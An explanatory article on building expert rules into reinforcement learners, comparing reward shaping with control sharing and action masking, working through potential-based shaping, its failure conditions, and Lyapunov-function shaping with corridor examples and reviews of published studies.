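# Reward shaping and control sharing: two ways to build expert rules into reinforcement learning, and their limits

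## Where an expert rule can enter a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, works out how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, described early uses in juggling and box-pushing robots, elevator dispatching and food packaging. The three authors noticed that the basic algorithm had never been enough, and that every working system also contained knowledge people had programmed in beforehand. Adding this knowledge took human effort and left the systems less autonomous, but without it the robots would have learned little of use within their working lives.

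An expert rule is knowledge from outside the learner: a measure of progress, a preferred action, a prohibition or a whole controller. There are two main ways to use one. Reward shaping adds a term derived from the rule to the reward during training. Action guidance leaves the reward unchanged and lets the rule influence which action the agent takes. The simplest form of action guidance is control sharing, in which the rule picks the action with probability β and the learner picks it otherwise. Kaelbling and colleagues recommended both ideas in the closing pages of their 1996 survey. Under "local reinforcement signals", they recommended rewarding an agent for steps in the right direction as well as for reaching the goal, and under "reflexes", programming some reasonable initial behaviour that learning could later override.

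The phrase "hand-built rule" covers two different kinds of human work. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along the path of a stable controller. An engineer usually writes it before learning starts, using knowledge of the system. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the program instead learns its guide from a human trainer who watches the agent and gives feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested a version in which the trainer presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. The program fits a model to those presses, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s.

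According to Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a person who writes rules in advance needs expertise about the task, the environment and the robot's sensors and motors, and usually programming skill too. The writer can state exactly when each rule applies and doesn't have to be present during the task. Giving feedback during the task takes much less expertise, but the person has to be there. Feedback also carries less information, because it indicates only whether a past action was good, and the agent still has to find the best action by trial and error.

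Researchers seldom measure these demands. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier study that had when they wrote *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*. They asked three experts and 48 computer science students to build their knowledge into learners across three tasks. Reward shaping seemed the most natural technique for most of them. But all 51 could program, and the study did not offer action guidance as an option, so it provides no basis for ranking the two families.

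### A corridor with a reward at the end

Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, from cell 0 to the goal in cell 5. It can step left or right, and a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run through the task). Every other step brings 0. This is the task reward, which defines success before anything is added to it.

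Researchers model such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The usual measure of a policy's success over time is the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns its reward on the fifth step, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while one that takes ten extra steps gets about 0.23.

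The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. In cell 4, moving right has a value of 1 and moving left has a value of 0.81, because stepping back delays the reward by two steps. An agent with correct action values could take the highest-valued action in every state. A learner has to estimate these values, so it must explore, which means sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best.

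The first difficulty is exploration. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with chess, where every move before the last brings a reward of zero. Such a reward is sparse, because informative values rarely arrive, and delayed, because good moves and blunders bring the same reward until the game ends. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random needs 30 steps on average to first reach a goal five cells away, and 2,550 if the goal is 50 cells away. Kaelbling and colleagues show a far worse environment, in which the number of random steps grows as 2ⁿ with the size n. On a grid of 3,277 cells with a reward only at the goal, the standard learning method took 531,000 steps to settle, even though its optimistic initial guesses drove it to try new cells.

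### One learning step, and the two places where a rule fits

That standard method is Q-learning. The agent observes its state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Then it updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. With α = 0.5 and a table that starts at zero, Q(4, right) rises to 0.5 when the agent first steps from cell 4 into the goal, and every other entry is still zero. The next time the agent steps from cell 3 to cell 4, Q(3, right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Values spread backwards from the goal through the table in this way, but only after the agent has reached the goal once by chance.

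An expert rule can enter this step at the choice of a, before the action reaches the environment, or at r, before the reward reaches the update. Changing r, called shaping, puts the rule directly into the value estimates. Suppose the rule adds 0.1 to the reward for each step right and subtracts 0.1 for each step left. After one step right from the start, Q(0, right) is 0.05, so the learner favours right in that cell without having seen the goal. Choosing a, called guidance, changes which experiences the estimates come from. If the rule always chooses right, the agent reaches the goal in five steps, but the only non-zero entry in the table is then Q(4, right) = 0.5, which comes entirely from the task reward.

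Reward shaping changes the reward the learner is trained on, so the best policy for the shaped reward may differ from the best policy for the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is a score assigned to each state and γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

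Guidance can do harm by keeping the agent from trying some actions. Kaelbling and colleagues call Q-learning exploration insensitive because its estimates converge to the true values however the agent picks its actions, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. A rule that always moves the agent right breaks that condition, since the agent never gathers evidence about moving left. This does no harm in the corridor, because the rule is correct there. Only Q-learning and its relatives are exploration insensitive. SARSA, the family of methods that Knox and Stone used, updates towards the value of the action that the agent takes next, so while a guide is choosing actions, the estimates describe the guided behaviour.

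The division into two entry points is coarse. Najar and Chetouani count four stages at which advice can act: the reward, the value function, the policy and the final decision. Some methods fit both categories. For example, the method Knox and Stone call Q augmentation adds β·Ĥ(s, a) to the action values both when the agent chooses and when it updates. Action biasing uses the same sum only when the agent chooses, so it counts as pure action guidance. Other methods affect neither the reward nor the choice directly. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024) lists two, imitation of expert demonstrations and informed starting values for Q.

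### Four forms of the same knowledge

Someone who knows where the goal is can express that knowledge in several forms. Each form can be used in either reward shaping or control sharing, though some combinations are harder than others.

| Form of rule | In the corridor | As extra reward | At the choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for states | 0.1 × cell number | Pay the change in score | Allow only actions that raise the score |
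| Preferred action | "Go right" | Bonus for right, penalty for left | Take right with probability β, or add a bonus to its value |
| Prohibition | "Never step left" | Fine for stepping left | Remove left from the options |
| Complete controller | A program that walks to cell 5 | Pay for agreement with the program | Let the program act on some steps |

A score for states is well suited to the reward, because the update happens after the agent has arrived in s′, when the new state's score is available. Using a score to choose an action is harder, because it requires predicting where each action leads. Control engineers can often make that prediction, which is why Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied Lyapunov functions to action selection. They restricted the agent to actions that make the system descend on the function. The resulting guarantee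 does not depend on the learner, and Perkins and Barto point out that it holds even if the agent chooses among these actions at random.

A preferred action can guide action selection directly, but using it as a reward requires an extra convention for turning it into numbers. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) assigns +r_h to the action the human thinks best and −r_h to every other action. The same values can then be added to the reward or used as a bonus during action selection, so the two uses can be compared on identical advice.

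Prohibitions belong even more clearly on the action side. A reward penalty teaches the learner only after it has taken the forbidden action, which is too late if that action breaks the robot. An action mask, a function m(s, a) equal to 1 for permitted actions and 0 for the rest, prevents the action, as does a shield, a module that blocks or replaces actions that violate a stated safety condition. A mask can also dictate what the learner does, because if it permits only one action, the learner must take it. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) extends masks from invalid actions to heuristic rules and provably optimal actions.

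A complete controller suits control sharing well because it specifies an action in every state. It can also be one of several ready-made controllers that the agent learns to switch between, as in Perkins and Barto's design, where the controllers are built so that any sequence of switches is safe. Or the agent can learn a correction to the controller's output, an approach called residual policy learning.

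*The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) comes close to isolating how much the route matters when the knowledge stays the same. An agent in a small grid had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the end. It received a set of correct facts, such as that a key opens a door, as extra features in its observations, as a mask on picking up and toggling objects, or as potential-based shaping for holding the key, seeing the door open and seeing the goal. Over thirty training runs per condition, the area under the learning curve was 0.39 without the facts, 0.43 with features, 0.65 with shaping and 0.69 with the mask. The agent solved the task in 29 runs with shaping, 26 with the mask and 21 without the facts. Both shaping and the mask beat the features, which mostly repeated what the agent could already see. The agent learned slightly faster with the mask and succeeded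 slightly more often with shaping, but the uncertainty ranges for success overlap, so these figures give little reason to prefer either when the facts are correct.

### Influence that fades and influence that stays

The last choice is how long the rule should influence the learner. Annealing reduces β over training so that the rule's influence fades. Knox and Stone required this in their 2010 experiments so that the set of optimal policies would be unchanged in the end. In their version of control sharing, the guide chose every action at first, and its probability of choosing was multiplied by 0.98 after each episode. On that schedule, the guide still makes about half the choices after 34 episodes, 13 per cent after 100 and 1 per cent after 228. They decayed the weight on their shaping reward by the same factor. While the guide acts, the learner updates its values as if it had chosen the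 action itself.

Fading suits a rule that is meant to speed up early learning and may be mediocre later. It makes no sense for a rule meant to prevent damage. The constraints of Perkins and Barto, for example, protect the system only while they are in force. Potential-based shaping can stay at full strength throughout training without changing which policies are best. It plays no part after training, because a trained policy can act without rewards.

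A permanent rule can take effect during training or only afterwards. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) tests one set of conditions for when an agent may pick up, toggle or drop an object, using a maze with a hidden key and a locked door. The rule blocks these actions unless the conditions hold, and triggers them when they do. The learner alone succeeded in 88.8 per cent of episodes. Switching the rule on only after training gave 90.0 per cent, a gain much smaller than the spread between runs. With the rule active during training as well, success rose to 98.2 per cent and the spread nearly disappeared. A third version, which trained part of the network to imitate the rule and then let the network act without it, reached 93.8 per cent, again with a wide spread. It also lost the guarantee that the agent takes these actions only when the conditions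 hold.

The best of these results came from having the rule handle objects from the first training step, so the learner only had to learn to reach the places where the rule would act. It never learned when to pick up a key or open a door, so the finished agent depends on the rule for both.

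## Turning a rule into extra reward

Under reward shaping, an agent learns whatever the combined reward pays for, and a sensible-looking bonus can pay for the wrong thing.

### A bonus for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their diagnosis that the reward function had rewarded circling. The agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

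A shorter version of the earlier corridor is enough to reproduce the problem. It has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, the goal in cell 3 still pays 1, and γ is now 0.99. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step forward. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns

0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 1.28.

An agent that steps back and forth between cells 0 and 1 for ever collects the bonus on every second step:

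0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03.

Following the loop earns far more reward than reaching the goal, so a learner that maximises this reward perfectly will never finish the task. A smaller bonus helps only if it is very small. Even at 0.021 per step, the loop earns more, because the agent can collect the bonus indefinitely but the goal reward only once.

Penalizing steps back works better. With a penalty of 0.1 for each one, the loop yields only about 0.05, because a nearly equal loss follows every gain.

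### Paying for the change in a score

Potential-based shaping generalizes that repair by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where the score Φ(s) is called the potential of state s. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, discounting each by the time at which it arrives:

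[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. The final term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), is zero if the path ends in a state with zero potential, and it approaches zero if the path never ends and Φ is bounded. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

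The same sum works from any state and after any first action, which gives the exact relation between the two sets of action values:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not only optimal ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. This matters because learners seldom reach the exact optimum.

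In the corridor, let Φ(s) = 0.1s in cells 0 to 2 and Φ = 0 at the goal. The three steps to the goal now bring extra rewards of 0.099, 0.098 and −0.2. After discounting, these add up to 0.099 + 0.097 − 0.196 = 0. In the loop, the agent gains 0.099 for the step forward and loses 0.1 for the step back. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.099, so the extra reward for each round trip is also zero.

| Path from cell 0 | Task reward only | With 0.1 per forward step | With potential-based shaping |
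|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.98 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 0 |

Shaping still gives the agent feedback on its first step, because moving right from cell 0 immediately yields a reward of 0.099. But the agent cannot accumulate such rewards by looping through the same cells.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, if the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, the potential form is the only kind of bonus on transitions guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to show that for that environment.

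The theorem allows any Φ, good or bad. The ideal choice is V*(s), the return from state s under the best policy. In the corridor, these values are 0.98, 0.99 and 1 for cells 0, 1 and 2. With Φ = V*, every correct step has a total reward of exactly 0 and every wrong step has a negative one, so the agent can judge each move immediately. V* is unknown until the task is solved, but a rough estimate may be available. For a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues estimated V* as minus the distance to the goal in cells, divided by 0.8. For a version in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the estimate on the number of flags already collected. A Lyapunov function with its sign reversed or a score from a language model can also serve as Φ.

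### Conditions that practice often breaks

The cancellation is exact only under conditions that are easy to violate in code. The first is that the potential must be zero in the final state of an episode. Otherwise, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains and adds a reward that depends on where the agent finishes. This does no harm in a corridor with one exit. But suppose two exits lie at the same distance, one with a reward of 1 and a potential of 0, the other with a reward of 0.5 and a potential of 1. Shaping makes the second exit worth about 1.49 on arrival, so the agent learns to prefer it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the analysis of this fault to Grześ (2017) and adds that a potential learned from data isn't guaranteed to be zero in the final state, so the programmer has to set it to zero there.

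Time limits introduce the same fault, but it is harder to notice. Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Unless the program sets the potential to zero on the last step, the agent gets extra reward for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the learner's. Suppose the corridor has a larger potential, Φ(s) = s, again with zero at the goal. If the shaping reward is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), an agent that walks to cell 2 and then moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 earns about 1.50, while one that reaches the goal earns 1.01. With the factor of 0.99 restored, the first agent earns 0 and the second earns 0.98. The error grows with the size of the potential. At Φ(s) = 0.1s the plain difference would do no harm, so a designer who tested only that setting would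 miss the problem.

Partial observation causes a different difficulty, because most of the theory takes Φ to be a function of the full state and many agents see only part of it. If two cells look identical to a robot but have different potentials, the robot keeps one value estimate for both, and the offset Φ(s) may no longer be equal for all actions in that estimate. Bahrpeyma describes how Eck and colleagues (2016) responded by defining the potential over the agent's beliefs about the state. Their result covers planning over a limited number of steps.

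Finally, the potential may change during training, for instance because the program keeps improving its estimate of V*. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves s and the one in force when it arrives in s′:

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The terms then cancel as before. But many modern learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of handling a stored step. If the learner keeps the old departure term and recomputes only the arrival term, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recomputes both with the current potential, each training round has a valid fixed potential, but the shaped task changes between rounds. The theorem does not cover what a neural network learns from such a series of tasks.

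### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to a Q-learner's initial action values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One starts with action values Q₀(s, a) and receives the task reward plus the shaping reward, while the other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Wiewiora proved by induction that both learners' values change by the same amount at every update. In the corridor, with a learning rate of 0.5 and Q₀ = 0, a first step right from cell 0 raises the shaped learner's entry by 0.5 × 0.099 = 0.0495. The second learner starts with a value of 0.1 for cell 1, so its entry also rises by 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.1) = 0.0495.

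The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any learner that chooses by comparing action values behaves identically in both cases. This covers the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action, and the usual exploratory policies, such as ε-greedy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε. Wiewiora concluded that, for a learner with a table, it is simpler to initialize the table with Φ and leave the reward unchanged.

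The equivalence also explains why a fixed potential needs no annealing. It works as a first guess about values, which experience gradually overwrites. A bad guess still slows learning. Wiewiora warns that when the initial values are below the true ones, a learner may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the environment to find the goal at all. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, the number is only polynomial.

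The level of the potential, as well as its shape, can matter for the same reason. Adding a constant c to Φ everywhere except the goal subtracts (1 − γ)c from the reward of each step that doesn't reach the goal. In theory the best policy stays the same, because all returns move equally, but the shift can change how long the agent takes to learn it. If the table starts at zero and c is positive, actions the agent has tried look slightly worse than untried ones, so the agent explores more. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) measurably improved shaping for neural-network learners with such a shift.

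### Expressing a preference between actions

Much expert knowledge takes the form "in this situation, do that", and a potential over states cannot say so directly, because it adds the same amount to every action in a state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed look-ahead advice in 2003 to deal with this. It gives a potential to each pair of state and action and adds γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The learned values are then too low by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add it back when it chooses:

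choose the action a with the highest Q_shaped(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

Without this correction, the advice can discourage the very action it recommends. In *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, Brys and Taylor give the example of a potential of 1 for one recommended action and 0 everywhere else. Taking the recommended action then lowers the agent's reward by about 1, because the agent moves from a high potential to a low one. The same happens in the corridor if every step right has a potential of 1 and every step left has 0. Going right twice adds −0.01 to the reward, while going left and then right adds 0.99. Once the agent adds Φ back, both come to 0.99, and the choice depends on the task reward. Look-ahead advice therefore applies the rule partly through the reward and partly when the agent chooses an action.

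Brys and Taylor also describe what they call shaping's hidden tuning problem. They write that most papers involve a lot of tuning beforehand, both to choose which knowledge to include and to set the size of the extra reward. Reported savings in training time don't count these tuning runs. Brys and Taylor suggest training several learners at once, on different rules and scales, and combining their votes.

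Harutyunyan and colleagues tried in 2015 to remove the need to design a potential at all. In their method, dynamic potential-based advice, the expert writes an ordinary reward, such as +1 for every move right or down in a grid. The program learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), from that advice with its sign reversed, and uses it as a changing potential. Once Φ settles, it satisfies on average

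Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The agent ends up receiving the expert's reward itself, apparently with the guarantee of potential-based shaping attached. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that no correction was necessary at the choice of action as long as Φ started at zero.

That was a mistake. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, redid the sum in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) and found that the action values are off by the current potential Φₜ, not the initial one. Starting the potential at zero therefore protects only the first step, and without a correction the method amounts to the naive bonus. In a four-cell grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal, the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding Φₜ back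 each time the agent chose an action restored the optimal policy.

When the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice steadily lowers Φ, so the value added back when the agent chooses an action is more negative than the values that shaped earlier rewards, which discourages the recommended actions.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore stopped changing the reward. Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), learns the task values from the task reward alone and learns the value of the advice separately. It adds the advice value only when the agent chooses an action, with a weight that falls to zero. Despite its name, PIES is annealed action biasing. It found the optimal policy under bad advice, and under good advice it learned faster than the unaided agent in a 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole, a task of balancing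 a pole on a moving cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues based how quickly the advice faded on its quality, which requires knowing that quality in advance. In the small grid, the influence lasted about 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one.

### Safe shaping without a potential

If a designer knows nothing about the environment, only the potential form is safe. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the information about the environment that becomes available once a learner has started to estimate task values. Preserving the optimal policies requires only that the best actions stay tied for best and that all others stay below them. Potential-based methods achieve this by making the total extra return the same for every action, which is stricter than necessary.

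ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the task return and the extra return. If the action at a given step is worse for the task than the current policy's average, but the extra reward would make it look at least as good overall, ADOPS lowers the extra reward until the action looks slightly worse than average. If the action is at least as good as average for the task, but the extra reward would make it look worse overall, ADOPS raises the extra reward until the action looks equal to the average. Otherwise, it leaves the extra reward unchanged. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a strictly preferable one.

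Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are extremely rare. The extra reward was random network distillation, an exploration bonus the agent receives for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus contains no expert knowledge of the game, so the results are evidence about the safety constructions more than about the value of rules.

The older constructions did badly. One subtracts all the episode's bonuses at the end. To cancel a bonus from the first step of an n-step episode, the final deduction must be 1/γⁿ⁻¹ times as large as the bonus, or about 23,000 times for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps. Agents trained this way never scored a point. A version that subtracts each bonus one step later avoided these huge deductions but still scored less than the uncorrected bonus. Forbes and colleagues also adapted PIES to fade the bonus over the first half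 of training. Performance was good at first, but it declined as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

All the ADOPS variants beat PIES, but only one beat the uncorrected bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). That variant phased in the correction because the early value estimates are poor. This limits what ADOPS can do for an expert rule, which has most influence before the agent has found any task reward. During that period, the estimates give the correction little basis for distinguishing good actions from bad.

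### What shaping saves

None of these guarantees ensures faster learning. A separate, smaller body of theory covers speed, and its most direct result is in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022). The paper assumes that the designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value of each state, and that the true value is never more than c times the estimate, for some c ≥ 1.

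Their algorithm adapts UCBVI, a standard method that explores by adding a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. First, it scales the bonus for an action to roughly Ṽ/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action, so the agent explores unpromising regions less. Second, it caps value estimates at c × Ṽ(s). Optimistic estimates lead the agent to explore unfamiliar regions, so the cap lets it rule out some regions without searching them fully. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good Ṽ lets it rule out the half that leads away from the goal.

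Gupta and colleagues measure the benefit by regret, the total reward an agent loses over T episodes by not yet acting optimally. In their bound, the part for states that Ṽ helps to rule out grows only with the logarithm of T, while the part for the remaining states grows with √T, as the standard method's bound does for all states. A better estimate leaves fewer remaining states, but if Ṽ rules out none, the agent still has to explore them all.

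The result shows that approximate knowledge of state values can greatly reduce the exploration needed. Gupta and colleagues use this knowledge to adjust the exploration bonus and the value estimates, and never add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Their result therefore does not show that adding this term to the reward of an ordinary Q-learner reduces exploration as much.

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) ties the speed of learning to the maximum expected hitting cost, which measures how costly it can be to get from one state to another. Potential-based shaping can change this cost by at most a factor of two. That limit is modest, but it applies to one measure of difficulty in a theory of agents that explore efficiently. Shaping can save far more time for an agent that wanders at random until it first finds a reward.

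*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares potential-based terms with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and reports only marginal gains in learning speed. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, which made them easier to tune. Given the tuning problem that Brys and Taylor describe, this may matter more to a practitioner than slightly faster learning.

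### How designers shape rewards in practice

Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use the potential form and usually adjust rewards by hand, accepting that this may change the best policy. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including all those they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They were confident that 13 of the papers used reward shaping, and 2 more arguably did.

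The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These behaviours usually go with good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues examined 8 of the 13 papers more closely, in most cases by corresponding with their authors. None of the 8 separated the shaping from the reward that defined the task, and none discussed policy invariance or any other guarantee. Two acknowledged using shaping, and only one discussed the drawbacks of shaping. That paper noted that its cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

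The review is five years old, covers one application and rests on judgements about which terms count as shaping. It does not establish how often the extra terms led to worse driving. Only 3 of the 8 papers reported the return that the agents had earned, so for most of them nobody could easily find out. Without the return, a reader who sees that a trained car collides too often cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise its reward or maximised a bad one. Knox and colleagues recommend fixing the task reward first, without reference to any learning algorithm, and defining the shaping separately, so that designers can tune the shaping without redefining success.

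## Lyapunov functions as expert rules

The theorem on potential-based shaping holds for any potential, so the designer still has to find a useful one. For machines that must reach a target and stay there, control engineers already have a method for building such functions.

### Stability and the Lyapunov conditions

Suppose a system's position s on a line changes at every step by a fixed rule, s′ = f(s). A target s\* is an equilibrium if f(s\*) = s\*, so the system stays there once it arrives. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of stability. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a smaller distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the target never strays further than ε from it. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and a system that starts close enough converges to the target.

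Checking these definitions directly would mean following every path for ever. Lyapunov's method needs only a check on single steps. The engineer looks for a continuous function V that satisfies

V(s\*) = 0

V(s) > 0 for every other s

V(f(s)) − V(s) ≤ 0 for every s

A function that passes all three proves that the target is stable. If V falls strictly everywhere except at the target, the target is asymptotically stable. (This V has nothing to do with V\*, the return under the best policy, although a good Lyapunov function sometimes resembles it with the sign reversed.)

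Suppose the target is 0 and V(s) = s². If the system halves its position at each step, V falls to a quarter of its value, so the system converges. If the position alternates between s and −s, V stays constant, so the system is stable but never reaches the target. If the position grows by 10 per cent per step, V rises by 21 per cent and the third condition fails.

A learner's system also depends on its actions, so engineers use a control Lyapunov function, which some available action can lower from every state except the target. Suppose the next position is s′ = 1.1s + a and the target is s = 0. With a = 0 the system drifts away from the target, but the action a = −0.6s halves the position, so s² qualifies. This proves that a stabilising controller exists, but does not make a learner choose it.

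### Paying the agent for losing energy

A Lyapunov function is low near the target and a potential should be high there, so the designer reverses the sign and sets Φ(s) = −V(s). The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) becomes V(s) − γV(s′). For an agent at s = 2 that can step one unit either way or stay put, with γ = 0.99, it gives:

| Move | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 | 4 − 0.99 × 1 | 3.01 |
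| Stay at 2 | 4 − 0.99 × 4 | 0.04 |
| From 2 to 3 | 4 − 0.99 × 9 | −4.91 |

Standing still earns a small bonus at each step because the discount factor shrinks the energy on arrival but not the energy on departure. This doesn't create a loophole like the one that sent the bicycle round in circles, because every path from 2 with bounded energy collects the same total bonus, V(2) = 4. For example, an agent that stays at 2 for ever collects 0.04 / (1 − 0.99) = 4, and one that walks straight to the target and stops collects 3.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 4. Whether standing still is worthwhile therefore depends only on the task reward.

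The bonus can still make the agent waste time early in training. If a Q-learner whose table starts at zero tries standing still first, the bonus raises that entry slightly above the others, and a greedy agent repeats the action until a random step takes it towards the target. The bonus grows with the energy, reaching 1 per step at s = 10.

Dong, Tang and Yuan (2020), in *Principled reward shaping for reinforcement learning via lyapunov stability theory*, developed Lyapunov-based shaping for learners that use neural networks. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, write the general form of such shaping as

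r′ = r + λ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], with Φ(s) = −V(s),

where λ sets its strength. According to their review, Dong and colleagues also changed how the agent picks actions. It maximises the learned action value plus a term similar to the shaping term, which makes the greedy policy asymptotically unbiased, meaning that any bias disappears in the limit. They tested the approach with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and PPO, which adjusts a policy directly in small steps, on the simulated control tasks of OpenAI Gym and MuJoCo. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Self-adaptive LSAC-PID Approach based on Lyapunov Reward Shaping for Mobile Robots*, summarise the outcome as faster training.

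The exact potential-based form can at most speed up training. Because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, it cannot stabilise an agent whose task rewards something else. If the task gives the most reward for hovering at s = 3, an agent shaped with V(s) = s² and trained to the optimum will hover at 3. The same invariance also makes mistakes hard to notice. In a worked example on balancing a pole, Kushwaha and Biron print the term with the sign reversed, as λ[γV(s′) − V(s)] added to the reward. A programmer who copied it would reward the agent 4.91 for moving from 2 to 3 and penalise it 3.01 for moving from 2 to 1, towards the target. The optimal policy would stay the same, since the reversed term is also potential-based, and the only symptom might be slow learning.

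Yu and colleagues avoid having to design an energy function by using the negative of the task reward. Their learner tunes the settings of a line-following robot's controller, and it trains on

R(t) + λ[R(t) − R(t−1)/γ],

which adds a bonus when the reward improves from one step to the next. Their proof assumes that the agent prefers the largest immediate reward at every step, which is a poor description of an agent that maximises long-term return. There is a better argument for the formula. From any moment on, the discounted bonuses telescope to −λR(t−1)/γ, and the agent can no longer change the previous reward. The optimum therefore survives, provided that rewards are bounded and the state includes the previous reward. In simulation, the shaped learner converged faster and controlled the robot more steadily than the same learner without shaping. The formula contains no knowledge beyond the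 task reward, however, so the gain says little about the value of an expert's energy function.

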